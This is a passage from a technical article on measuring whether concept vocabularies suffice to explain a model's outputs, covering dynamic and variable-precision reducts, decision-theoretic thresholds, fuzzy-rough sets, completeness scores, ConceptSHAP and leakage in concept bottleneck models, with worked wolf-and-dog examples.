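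A reduct can depend on a handful of inputs, so Jan Bazan and colleagues introduced dynamic reducts, which remain stable across random samples of the table's rows. The tester draws many such samples, finds the reducts of each, and keeps the reducts of the full table that recur in at least a chosen share of the samples. The concepts that belong to every dynamic reduct form the dynamic core.

Leaving out one photo at a time from the wolf and dog table gives these reducts for preserving γ:

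| Photo left out | Reduct |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 or 8 | {C} |
| 4, 9 or 10 | {G, C} |

The reduct {C} recurs in seven of the ten smaller tables, so it would pass a 60% requirement but not a 90% one. Without photo 4, for instance, profile 110 becomes consistent, and the grey coat is needed to distinguish it from the mixed profile 100. The collar is in every reduct, but whether the coat is needed depends on three photos.

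The results also depend on how the tester samples the rows. *Optimization Analysis on Dynamic Reduction Algorithm* (2018) identifies flaws in an earlier sampling method and proposes a replacement that also determines the sample size. No sampling method can separate two concepts that always occur together, such as "collar" and "indoors" in the earlier example.

### When one wrong value fails a whole profile

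Suppose the concepts do determine the model's outputs, but 1% of the inputs recorded under each profile belong to another profile with a different output. A profile with ten inputs has a 90% chance of staying consistent. The chance falls to 37% with 100 inputs and 5% with 300. Collecting more inputs makes accidental passes less likely but accidental failures more likely.

Wojciech Ziarko addressed this problem in *Variable precision rough set model* (1993) by allowing each profile a limited share of exceptions. The share of profile p that falls outside a decision set X is

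c(p, X) = 1 − |p ∩ X| / |p|.

The tester chooses a tolerance t, where 0 ≤ t < 0.5, and counts the profile as belonging to X if c(p, X) ≤ t. Because t is below one half, no profile can belong to two decisions. When X is the profile's most common decision, c(p, X) is the conflict ratio. The enlarged positive region therefore contains every input whose profile has a conflict ratio of at most t. Setting t to 0 gives Pawlak's original model.

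| Profile | Conflict ratio | Status with t = 0 | Status with t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 (photos 1–4) | 0.25 | boundary | wolf |
| 111 (photos 5, 6) | 0 | dog | dog |
| 001 (photos 7, 8) | 0 | dog | dog |
| 100 (photos 9, 10) | 0.5 | boundary | boundary |

A tolerance of 25% raises γ for the wolf and dog table from 0.4 to 0.8, while a tolerance of 24% would leave it at 0.4. When a small change in tolerance makes this much difference, it is better to report γ for a range of tolerances than for one.

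The new γ happens to equal the accuracy ceiling of 80%, but the two are based on different photos. The ceiling includes photos 1 to 3, photos 5 to 8, and either photo 9 or photo 10. The new γ includes photos 1 to 8, even though the rule for profile 110 is wrong about photo 4.

A tolerance also breaks the rule that adding a concept can never lower γ. Suppose we add the concept "snow", which only photos 3 and 4 show. Profile 110 splits into photos 1 and 2, both "wolf", and photos 3 and 4, one "wolf" and one "dog". The second pair has a conflict ratio of 0.5, which is above the tolerance, so γ falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A search for a small vocabulary can therefore go wrong if it assumes that γ never falls as concepts are added.

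A fixed percentage tolerance is a crude test for annotation errors because the expected number of errors depends on the size of the profile. Suppose errors put 2% of inputs in the wrong profile, and two profiles each have a conflict ratio of 25%. In a profile of four inputs, that ratio means one exception, which is unremarkable because at least one will occur about 8% of the time. In a profile of 400, it means 100 exceptions, which would need another explanation because errors would account for only about eight.

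A tester who has measured the annotation error rate on a sample can instead calculate how many exceptions such errors would produce in each profile. Profiles with many more exceptions than that should stay in the boundary region.

### Thresholds from the costs of errors

Decision-theoretic rough sets, which Yiyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 1990, set the thresholds according to how serious each kind of error is. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) describes the method with three possible actions for each profile. For the output "wolf", the actions are to accept that inputs with the profile get this output, to reject that claim, or to leave the question open.

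Each action has one cost if an input is in the "wolf" set and another if it is not, which makes six costs in all:

| | Output is "wolf" | Output is not "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | λPP | λPN |
| Leave open | λBP | λBN |
| Reject | λNP | λNN |

Let p be the share of the profile's inputs with the output "wolf". Accepting costs no more on average than leaving the question open when

λPP·p + λPN·(1 − p) ≤ λBP·p + λBN·(1 − p).

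Solving for p gives the threshold for acceptance, α. The same comparison between rejecting and leaving open gives the threshold for rejection, β:

α = (λPN − λBN) / [(λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP)]

β = (λBN − λNN) / [(λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)]

When β is below α, the best choice is to accept a profile at α or above, reject it at β or below, and leave it undecided in between.

Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct claim, 1 for leaving a profile open, and 4 for a wrong claim of either kind. Then α is 3/4 and β is 1/4. Profile 110 is accepted because three of its four outputs are "wolf". Profile 100 stays open because half of its outputs are "wolf", and the other two profiles are rejected. A tolerance of 25% gives the same result, so choosing that tolerance amounts to treating a wrong claim as four times as bad as leaving a profile open. If the penalty for a wrong claim were 10, α would be 0.9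 and profile 110 would stay open.

Pawlak's original model is the special case where α is 1 and β is 0. Ziarko's model is the case where α = 1 − β, with α above one half. The thresholds need not be symmetrical, so a clinic could demand much stronger evidence for "the model never outputs melanoma here" than for "the model always outputs melanoma here".

Liu and colleagues applied the method to oil exploration, where the actions are to invest, to investigate further or not to invest. The thresholds for the probability of oil were 0.17 and 0.40 for one type of oilfield and 0.62 and 0.65 for another, so with a 50% chance of oil, a company should invest in the first and turn down the second. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is estimating the costs. This may be even harder for explanations, because the harm from a misleading explanation depends on what people do with it.

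Clark, Gao and Grzymala-Busse (2017), in *A Comparison of Mining Incomplete and Inconsistent Data*, tested how much the threshold affects prediction. They derived 62 datasets with conflicts and 142 with missing values from eight numerical datasets. An algorithm then learned rules from lower, middle and upper approximations of each decision set, which correspond to strict, intermediate and very loose thresholds. Error rates differed little between the three in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests rules on inputs left out of the learning.

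The experiment is only indirect evidence about testing a concept vocabulary, because Clark and colleagues measured how well rules predict the labels in a dataset. They also created the conflicts by dividing numerical values into coarser ranges, so the exceptions did not come from annotation mistakes. Two thresholds can lead to similar error rates but very different values of γ, as tolerances of 24% and 25% do for the wolf and dog table.

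In the same experiments, missing values did more harm than conflicts, although Clark and colleagues caution that the two are hard to put on a common scale. Error rates were lower when they treated a missing value as lost than when they let it match every possible value. This is another reason to keep "not recorded" as a separate entry in a decision table.

### Continuous concept scores

Soft concept scores make inputs hard to match, because almost every input has its own exact profile, and rounding can separate nearly equal scores. Fuzzy-rough sets, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade introduced in 1990, use degrees of similarity between inputs instead of a yes-or-no match.

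Let R(x, y) be the similarity of two inputs, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (indistinguishable). In general, the degree to which x belongs to the lower approximation of a set X is

lower(X)(x) = min over y of I(R(x, y), X(y)),

where X(y) is the degree to which y belongs to X, and I is a fuzzy version of "if … then". One common choice is I(a, b) = max(1 − a, b). When each input has exactly one decision, the formula for x's own decision reduces to

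pos(x) = min of 1 − R(x, y), over all y with d(y) ≠ d(x).

An input therefore scores high if every input with a different output is quite unlike it. The fuzzy γ is the average of pos(x) over all inputs. If R is 1 for inputs with the same profile and 0 for all others, the fuzzy γ equals the ordinary γ.

Suppose photos 1 to 6 have the same scores for ears and coat but these collar scores:

| Photo | Collar score | Output | Nearest score with another output | pos(x) |
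|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | W | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | W | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | W | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | D | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | D | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.95 | D | 0.20 | 0.75 |

With similarity defined as 1 minus the difference between the scores, the fuzzy γ is 0.43. Rounding the scores at 0.5 gives an ordinary γ of 2/6, or 0.33, while grouping by exact scores gives 1.

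The similarity measure has a large effect on the result. With the same model and photos, the fuzzy γ rises to 0.75 if similarity falls evenly to zero at a score difference of 0.5, and to 1 if similarity reaches zero at a difference of 0.25. As with cut points, the measure should reflect which differences people can recognise, and the tester should choose it before looking at the outputs.

This similarity measure also assumes that a difference of 0.1 means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which may not be true of a network's probabilities. With several concepts, the tester must also decide how to combine the similarities. Taking the lowest one lets a clear difference in a single concept separate two inputs, while averaging can hide that difference if the inputs agree on dozens of other concepts.

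Słowiński, Stefanowski and colleagues (2000) point out in *Rough set based processing of inconsistent information in decision analysis* that similarity need not work in both directions. People say that a child resembles a parent, or a copy resembles a painting, but not the reverse.

Fuzzy-rough sets are still sensitive to wrong annotations, because pos(x) depends on the single most similar input with a different output. Variable precision versions therefore add a tolerance.

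### What a tolerance can hide

Słowiński and colleagues argue against dismissing inconsistencies as noise or error. They study human decisions, where conflicts can come from hesitation, changing preferences or an imprecise description. They recommend keeping certain and uncertain conclusions separate. Hesitation cannot cause conflicts in a deterministic model, but an imprecise description can, and the sufficiency test is meant to detect this.

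Suppose 1,000 skin images have the same concept profile. A model outputs "benign" for 980 of them and "melanoma" for the 20 that contain a ruler. The conflict ratio is 2%, so a tolerance of 5% would put the profile in the positive region. But in a clinic that always photographs lesions with a ruler, the model would output "melanoma" for every lesion with this profile.

Annotation errors could also produce 20 exceptions, so the percentage alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The tester needs to list the exceptions in every tolerated profile and look at their images. Reporting γ both with and without the tolerance lets readers see how much of the result depends on ignoring exceptions.

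Weighing how bad each error is can help to set a stricter threshold where a missed exception would be serious. If wrongly claiming that a profile leads to "benign" is 100 times as bad as leaving the question open, the threshold is 99%, and the profile with the rulers stays open at 98%. If only five of the 1,000 images had a ruler, the profile would still pass at 99.5%, and the rulers would show up only in the list of exceptions.

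## Completeness scores and how they differ from table consistency

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks usually test whether concepts suffice by training a predictor that receives only concept scores and comparing its accuracy with the model's, rather than by building a decision table. A completeness score measures how much of the model's accuracy this predictor recovers. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed the version that most later work builds on or criticises.

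### The terms of the score

Yeh and colleagues cut a trained model f in two at a chosen layer. The lower layers turn an input into activations, the network's internal numbers. The upper layers, h, turn the activations into a probability for each class. (In the earlier account of bottleneck models, f and g meant something else.) The score measures how well h still works when it receives only what the concepts preserve:

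1. Each concept is a vector of length 1, which picks out a direction in the space of activations.
2. A concept's score for one part of the input, such as a patch of an image, is the inner product of the concept vector with that part's activations. Scores below a threshold become 0, and the scores for each part are then rescaled to length 1.
3. A learned map g turns the concept scores back into a full set of activations. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units.
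4. The upper layers h, left unchanged, make a prediction from the rebuilt activations.

Write v(x) for all the concept scores of input x, and a for the accuracy of random guessing. Then

completeness = [best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) over all maps g − a] / [accuracy of f(x) − a].

Both accuracies compare predictions with the true labels. Suppose a two-class model is right 90% of the time and the best predictor from concept scores is right 80% of the time. With a = 0.5, the completeness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

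Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its m concepts are present (the XOR function). Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. The full set of m concepts has a completeness of 1. If any one is left out, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every combination of the others, so the completeness drops to 0. In a table that contains every combination equally often, γ also drops from 1 to 0. The earlier snow and night example is the case m = 2. TCAV can miss such concepts because it assumes a first-order relationship between a concept and the output.

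Yeh and colleagues used the score to discover concepts. Their algorithm adjusts the concept vectors and g together to improve the predictions. It also rewards concepts that strongly resemble their closest patches and penalises concepts that resemble each other. People then look at the patches and try to name each concept. A tester who already has a vocabulary can instead use TCAV to find a vector for each named concept. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, does this.

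### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness score among the concepts. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Write η(S) for the completeness of a set of concepts S. The share of concept i is

s(i) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)].

This is the average rise in completeness when concept i joins, taken over every order in which the m concepts could be added one by one. It is the only rule with four properties:

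- The shares add up to the completeness of the full set.
- Two concepts that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- A concept that never changes the score gets 0.
- If two completeness scores are combined as a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.

Suppose we score the concepts in the wolf and dog table against the model's outputs, with a baseline of 0.5. Completeness is then 0.6 for every subset that includes the collar and 0.2 for every other subset. The collar's share is 0.4, and ears and coat get 0. The shares add up to 0.4 instead of 0.6 because always answering "dog" already scores 0.2 with an empty vocabulary. The first property is exact only when an empty vocabulary scores 0.

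If we add the "indoors" column, which always matches the collar column, the two concepts score 0.2 each, instead of the 0 they scored on Pawlak and Skowron's significance measure. "Indoors" scores 0.2 even if the model doesn't use backgrounds. In the XOR example, each concept scores 1/m.

The number of concept subsets doubles with every added concept, so Yeh and colleagues used regression to estimate each concept's share of the completeness score. ConceptSHAP scores apply to a whole dataset or class, so they cannot explain a single decision.

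### The original experiments

Yeh and colleagues first tested their discovery method on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. They showed 20 graduate students the image patches closest to each discovered concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. Each student saw the results of two methods, so eight students judged each of the five methods. The students identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, and averaged between 2.75 and 3.9 with the other four.

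The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a set of photos of 50 kinds of animal, and a network with 90% accuracy. The method found 70 concepts, or 53 after removing near-duplicates. Completeness stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of settings. With 50 classes, random guessing is right 2% of the time, so a completeness of 0.9 means an accuracy of about 81% from concept scores alone. Grass was an important concept for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and a vocabulary of body parts would leave it out.

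In the third experiment, a network with 90% accuracy classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% with a baseline of 0.5. Their ConceptSHAP shares were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 rather than 0.97. The gap may come from estimating the shares by regression.

Two of the film review concepts are easy to recognise. Phrases close to one often contain "worst" and "awful", and those close to the other contain "excellent" and "perfect". A third is harder to name because its most frequent words include "movies", "like" and "see". A set of directions can therefore be nearly complete before anyone knows what all of them mean. Yeh and colleagues say that if a highly complete set makes no sense to people, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain.

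A further experiment added phrases close to each concept to the end of the test reviews. Phrases from the "awful" concept lowered the average score for a positive review from 0.516 to 0.103, and phrases from the "excellent" concept raised it to 0.678. This shows that the output responds to such phrases, but not that the concepts are sufficient to explain it.

### How completeness relates to the accuracy ceiling

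When concept values are discrete and g can be any function, the best accuracy in the numerator is the accuracy ceiling:

1. The prediction h(g(v(x))) depends only on the concept profile of x, so no choice of g can beat the majority rule.
2. Some g matches the majority rule. For a profile with a "wolf" majority, g can return the activations of photo 1, from which h outputs "wolf". For a profile with a "dog" majority, it can return those of photo 5.

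The second step also reveals a weakness in the score. Yeh and colleagues kept the upper layers partly so that the score would reflect the model's own structure. But if g is flexible enough, it can act as a lookup table and make h produce any desired output. A high score then shows that the concept scores contain the necessary information, but not that the model computes its output from those concepts.

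Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, proved the connection for a single yes-or-no concept c and a model with two outputs, +1 and −1. They replaced the true labels with the model's outputs, because the aim is to explain the model. For example, whether borrowers repaid their loans is irrelevant to how much their profession influenced a model's loan decisions. Their Theorem 4.1 can be written as

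best accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × sum over both values of c of (|average output| × share of inputs).

The proof uses the majority rule, which assigns each concept value its more common output. For the collar, let "wolf" be +1 and "dog" be −1. The six photos without a collar have four "wolf" outputs and two "dog" outputs, so their average is 1/3. The four photos with a collar have an average of −1. The best accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1/3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.8, the same ceiling we found by counting.

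The same formula works for whole profiles:

| Profile | Average output | Share of photos | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 111 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 001 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, so the best accuracy is again 0.8. When accuracy is measured against the model's own outputs, the model's accuracy is 1, so the denominator of the completeness score is 1 − 0.5. Completeness is therefore (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6, the same as the sum of the contributions.

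The two consistent profiles contribute 0.4, which is γ. The other 0.2 comes from profile 110, where three of the four photos have the same output. This majority counts partially toward completeness but not toward γ, so completeness can never be lower than γ on the same table. This also holds with k possible decisions and a baseline of 1/k, since the most common decision in a profile covers at least 1/k of its inputs.

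Feng and colleagues also distinguish sufficiency from necessity. All four "wolf" photos lack a collar, so in this table the absence of a collar is necessary for the output "wolf". It is not sufficient, because two photos without a collar have the output "dog". Feng and colleagues show that an averaged form of TCAV approximates necessity under strong assumptions about the final layer.

An earlier study, *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021), used a score close to the majority rule on real networks that classify graphs or the nodes in them. It grouped nodes with similar activations into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. Its completeness score is the test accuracy of a decision tree that receives only these concepts, without the model's upper layers. When a node's only concept is its cluster, the tree can at best pick one answer per cluster. The average score over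 seven datasets was 0.753, with no correction for random guessing.

No published study appears to report γ and completeness for the same network, so the comparison between them rests on the definitions.

### Why the two can disagree

When completeness is scored against true labels, a model and a concept predictor that are each right on 90% of inputs give a completeness of 1, but they may agree on as few as 80% of inputs. In the film review experiment, completeness was 0.97, but the two could disagree on up to about 21% of reviews.

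The score can exceed 1, as it does if photos 1 to 4 show wolves and the rest show dogs. Ears, coat and collar then determine the animal perfectly, while the model is right on only eight of the ten photos. Completeness against the true labels is (1 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5), or about 1.67, even though no rule that uses these concepts can reproduce more than 80% of the model's outputs.

Suppose every profile has a 90/10 split between two outputs. Table consistency γ is 0, but completeness against the outputs is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. This may be a fair score if half the profiles have a "wolf" majority and half a "dog" majority. But if "dog" is the majority in every profile, completeness is still 0.8 even though the concepts predict the output no better than the rule "always dog".

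Setting the baseline to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer solves this problem. The useless concepts then score 0, and the score for the wolf and dog table falls from 0.6 to (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. With this baseline, completeness can be lower than γ. For example, pointed ears alone have a γ of 0.2 but a completeness of 0, because they do not improve on always answering "dog".

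In the earlier coin-toss example with 14 concepts, γ was about 0.97 by chance, but completeness on new inputs would be close to 0.

A learned predictor can also do better than a table on new inputs. Suppose the model outputs "wolf" whenever there is no collar, and the vocabulary has 14 concepts. Most new inputs will have a profile that is not in the table, so the table gives no answer for them. A learned predictor can use other profiles to learn that only the collar matters.

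The definition uses the best possible g, but a tester has only the g that training produced. A low score may therefore mean that training went badly. γ and the ceiling do not have this problem, because a tester calculates them by counting.

A continuous concept score can carry more information than the concept's name, as in soft CBMs. Yeh and colleagues also keep separate scores for each part of the input. In one layer of the image network VGG-16, there are 49 parts, so ten concepts give 490 scores, which also record where each concept appears. A predictor can use all this extra detail. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly argues that nothing forces a concept's score in a CBM to contain only information about that concept. Rounding the scores to "present" or "absent" before calculating completeness removes much of the extra detail.

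### What newer measures changed

Several newer measures compare predictions with the model's own outputs. Kůr and colleagues define the model completeness error as the smallest error with which any function of the concept scores can reproduce those outputs. They measure it as root mean square error, so it covers the model's numerical scores as well as its top class.

For discrete profiles, the best function gives each profile the average output of its inputs. The error is 0 only if all inputs in a profile have exactly the same output scores, which is stricter than γ = 1. In the earlier example, photos 7 and 8 share a consistent profile, but the model gives them a 2% and a 45% probability of "wolf". The best single prediction for the two is 23.5%, which is 21.5 percentage points off for each.

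Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts in ResNet-50, an image network. Extra training of the predictor reduced the error by at most about 9%. A better predictor might still exist, so the measured error is only an upper limit on the true error. A CBM always has an error of 0 by this measure, because it computes its output from its concept scores. As with the sufficiency test on a CBM's own predicted values, this does not show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

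*FACE* (2025) also compares outputs, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reports that predictions from ten top-ranked concepts matched predictions from the full set of concepts 62–88% of the time. But the full set's predictions came from a new linear classifier trained on the concepts, so this agreement does not show how well the concepts explain the original networks' decisions.

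#### Simpler predictors

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to complex predictors. If getting from the concepts to the output takes a network with a million parameters, a person who sees only the concepts still does not know how the model reached its decision. Their measure, SURF, instead multiplies each concept score by the importance that the explanation assigns to it and adds up the results. It then compares the outputs for all classes.

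The test of the measures used a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. A perfect explanation, taken directly from the weights of the final layer, should score well, and random concepts should score badly. SURF's predictions matched the model's top class 100% of the time for the perfect explanation and 1.3% of the time for the random concepts. With a learned map in the style of Yeh and colleagues, the match was 9.02% for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the random concepts.

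The perfect concepts contain everything the final layer uses, so the 9.02% must reflect a failure of the learned map. But the test is not quite fair to the original score, because Kumar and Ahuja computed each class's output from that class's own concepts, whereas Yeh and colleagues give g all the concept scores at once. The results also depended heavily on the training method. With a different training objective, the random concepts scored only 6.1%.

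In the same experiments, concepts from one existing method, ICE, matched the top class 98.9% of the time under SURF, but the error in the class probabilities was 0.628 on a scale from 0 to 1. γ and the ceiling also do not measure this kind of error when the decision column records only the top class.

SURF has the opposite limitation, since it can give a poor score to concepts that suffice but combine in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. In the earlier XOR example, snow and night fully determine the output, so γ = 1, but no weighted sum of the two gets more than three of the four photos right.

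#### Smaller sets of concepts

Other measures assess how few concepts are enough, which is close to the search for a reduct. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranks the concepts in a CBM by how much the score for the true class changes when each one is masked. It then removes the concepts in that order, or restores them one by one, and tracks performance. Completeness here means that a few concepts provide most of the evidence. The ranking can miss concepts that substitute for each other. If a model outputs "dog" whenever it detects either a collar or an indoor background, masking one may barely change the score when the other is present.

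*ReCBM* (2026) calls a set of concepts sufficient if it at least matches the full model's accuracy on both the task and the concepts. Its search is greedy, so it may not find the smallest sufficient set. A set that matches the full model's accuracy can also lead to different decisions on individual inputs.

#### Concepts that the model bypasses

Some CBMs have a side channel, an extra path that carries information to the final layers without passing through the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model depends on this channel. Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer receives information about the input. With 1,000 test inputs, the inequality the paper uses gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage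 points, not the 2 points in its example.

They contrast this with an information-based completeness score that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022. That score divides the information that the concepts give about the label by the information that the concepts and the input give together. For a deterministic model's outputs, it becomes

1 − H(decision | concepts) / H(decision),

which is 0.46 for the wolf and dog table. Debot and Marra point out that this score can be 1 even if the final layer ignores the concepts and uses only the side channel. This happens when the side channel carries information that the concepts also contain.

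γ cannot detect this either. In one of their datasets, each input is a pair of handwritten digits and the task is to add them. The digits are the concepts, so a model that always gives the right sum has γ = 1. Yet even models that could have computed the sum from the concepts relied heavily on the side channel when trained only for accuracy. A penalty for using the side channel during training largely removed this dependence.

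A model can have a low independence score even when its concepts are sufficient. For example, if the final layer can only add up weighted concepts, it may need the side channel to compute an XOR rule, even though the concepts determine the answer.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Wolf and dog table |
|---|---|---|
| For what share of inputs do the concepts guarantee the model's output? | γ | 0.4 |
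| How many outputs can the best rule reproduce? | Accuracy ceiling | 80% |
| How much better is that rule than a baseline? | Completeness against outputs | 0.6 (random guessing) or 0.5 ("always dog") |
| How much uncertainty about the output do the concepts remove? | Information-based completeness | 0.46 |
| How much of the model's accuracy on true labels can the concepts recover? | Completeness as Yeh and colleagues define it | 1.67 if photos 1–4 show wolves |
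| How much does each concept add to completeness? | ConceptSHAP | Collar 0.4, others 0 |
| Which concepts could we drop without lowering γ? | Reduct | Ears and coat |
| Does the rule work on new inputs? | Completeness on held-out inputs | Needs more photos |
| How closely can the concepts reproduce the model's numerical scores? | Model completeness error | Needs the scores |
| Does a simple weighted sum of concepts reproduce the outputs? | SURF | Needs concept scores and importances |
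| Does the model depend on a path around its concepts? | Sidechannel Independence Score | Needs a model with a side channel |

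## When concept scores carry more than their names say

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can make nearly perfect decisions with a vocabulary that has little to do with them. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, models were tested on identifying an object's shape when the named concepts covered only other properties, such as colour and size. A soft CBM predicted every concept correctly and identified the shape 99.9% of the time. Two models that pass on only yes-or-no concept values were right 24% of the time.

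The exact values of the soft CBM's scores must have carried information about shape. A completeness score computed from them would be close to 1, even though nobody could work out the shape from colour and size.

### Two kinds of leakage

Suppose again that photos 1 to 4 show wolves and the other six show dogs, and that a soft CBM produces these collar scores:

| Photos | Animal | Collar in the photo | Collar score |
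|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | wolf | no | 0.1 |
| 9, 10 | dog | no | 0.3 |
| 5–8 | dog | yes | 0.9 |

Every score is correct when rounded at 0.5. But the exact scores identify the animal without error. Knowing only whether a photo shows a collar isn't enough to do that, because the six photos without a collar include four wolves and two dogs.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* measures such effects with mutual information. I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Write cᵢ for the annotated value of concept i, ĉᵢ for the model's score, y for the true label and H for entropy. Concept-task leakage (CTL) is the extra information that a score gives about the label:

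CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Inter-concept leakage (ICL) is the extra information that two concepts' scores give about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Both formulas subtract the information in the annotated values because real concepts are informative too. A collar is good evidence that an animal is a dog. In the example, the real collars remove 43% of the uncertainty about the animal and the scores remove all of it, so CTL is 0.57. The collar scores also reveal the coat, since a score of 0.1 always goes with a grey coat and 0.3 never does. If the coat scores are the correct values, ICL for the pair is 0.45.

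Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

This is the information that the scores add about the label once every annotated value is known. In the example it is zero, because ears, coat and collar together identify every animal. The collar score only duplicates information from the coat column. A high CTL therefore does not prove that the vocabulary lacks anything. A low CTL is not fully reassuring either, because two scores may reveal the label only when combined, as snow and night did in the earlier XOR example.

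The measure of Makonnen and colleagues has a direct connection to the decision table. Replace the true label with the model's decision d. In a CBM without a side channel, the scores determine the decision, so H(d | ĉ, c) is zero and

I(d; ĉ | c) = H(d | c).

The sufficiency criterion requires the right-hand side to be zero. If the model in the original wolf and dog table were such a CBM, its leakage would be 0.52 bits, out of 0.97 bits of uncertainty about its decisions. Neither paper makes this substitution. Wrong annotations would also raise the figure, just as leakage does.

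### Paths around the scores

Some models also have a side channel, or bypass, around the concept scores. Their final network computes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is a set of extra numbers that no concept constrains. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage too.

A bypass is harder to notice in a concept embedding model (CEM). For each concept, a CEM computes a probability p and two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". It passes on the mixture

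v = p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻.

A user sees only p, but both vectors depend on the whole image. Two photos with the same collar probability can therefore give the final network very different vectors.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that CEMs trained on the CUB bird images kept essentially the same accuracy when up to 90% of the concepts were removed. It also found that training a CEM harder on its concepts reduced leakage in the probabilities but increased the information the vectors contained about other concepts. Measuring only the probabilities would miss this leakage in the vectors.

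### Testing the measures

The same study compared CTL and ICL with the effect of correcting every concept by hand. If the final network relies on leaked information, replacing the scores with true values removes that information and lowers accuracy. The study measured the shortfall against a final network trained on the true values. Two soft CBMs for images of 3D shapes predicted all concepts and labels correctly. After correction, one matched the accuracy of the network trained on true values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. CTL and ICL both ranked the second model as having more leakage.

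Over eight dataset settings, including CUB and a set of skin images, the scores had these correlations with the shortfall:

| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| ICL | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Oracle Impurity Score (an older measure) | −0.06 | 0.82 |

CTL beat the older measure in all eight settings, and ICL beat it in five. Leakage was usually higher when the concept list was incomplete (14 of 15 comparisons) or when the final network was too simple for the true rule (7 of 9). Training harder on the concepts reduced leakage in soft CBMs but never removed it.

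CTL and ICL were also close to zero for hard CBMs, which the study treats as free of leakage by construction. This check is weaker than it seems, because earlier work cited by Makonnen and colleagues found some leakage in hard CBMs too, though less. CTL could hardly detect such leakage on CUB with class-level values. The species fixes each annotated value, so I(cᵢ; y) equals H(cᵢ), the most information that a yes-or-no value with that frequency can carry. A hard prediction can exceed this only if it is more evenly split between yes and no than the annotated value.

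Makonnen and colleagues estimate their own measure by training two classifiers, one on the annotated values and one on the annotated values plus the model's scores, and comparing their prediction losses. They tested the estimate on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage. It usually fell as they reduced the leakage, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Random forests often produced negative estimates, which are impossible for true mutual information. A particular value is hard to interpret because all the data were synthetic and the experiments tested whether the estimate moves in the right direction.

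Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, used a simpler check. They rounded a model's own concept scores to yes or no and fed them to its final network. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present, so if accuracy falls, the final network was using more than the yes-or-no values.

They tried this on generated images of two types of fictional robot. When an AI model had chosen or labelled the concepts, correcting all of them with true values lowered a concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 72–74% to 54–68%. Replacing the scores with the model's own rounded scores lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the damage came from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values were. When the concepts came from the true labelling rule, correcting them all raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop with rounded scores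 on two real datasets. The rounding check cannot detect information that survives rounding.

### The audit of CUB

Rounding concept scores still leaves in them much of the information that their names don't describe. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of where concept models get their accuracy on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos that is the standard test for such models.

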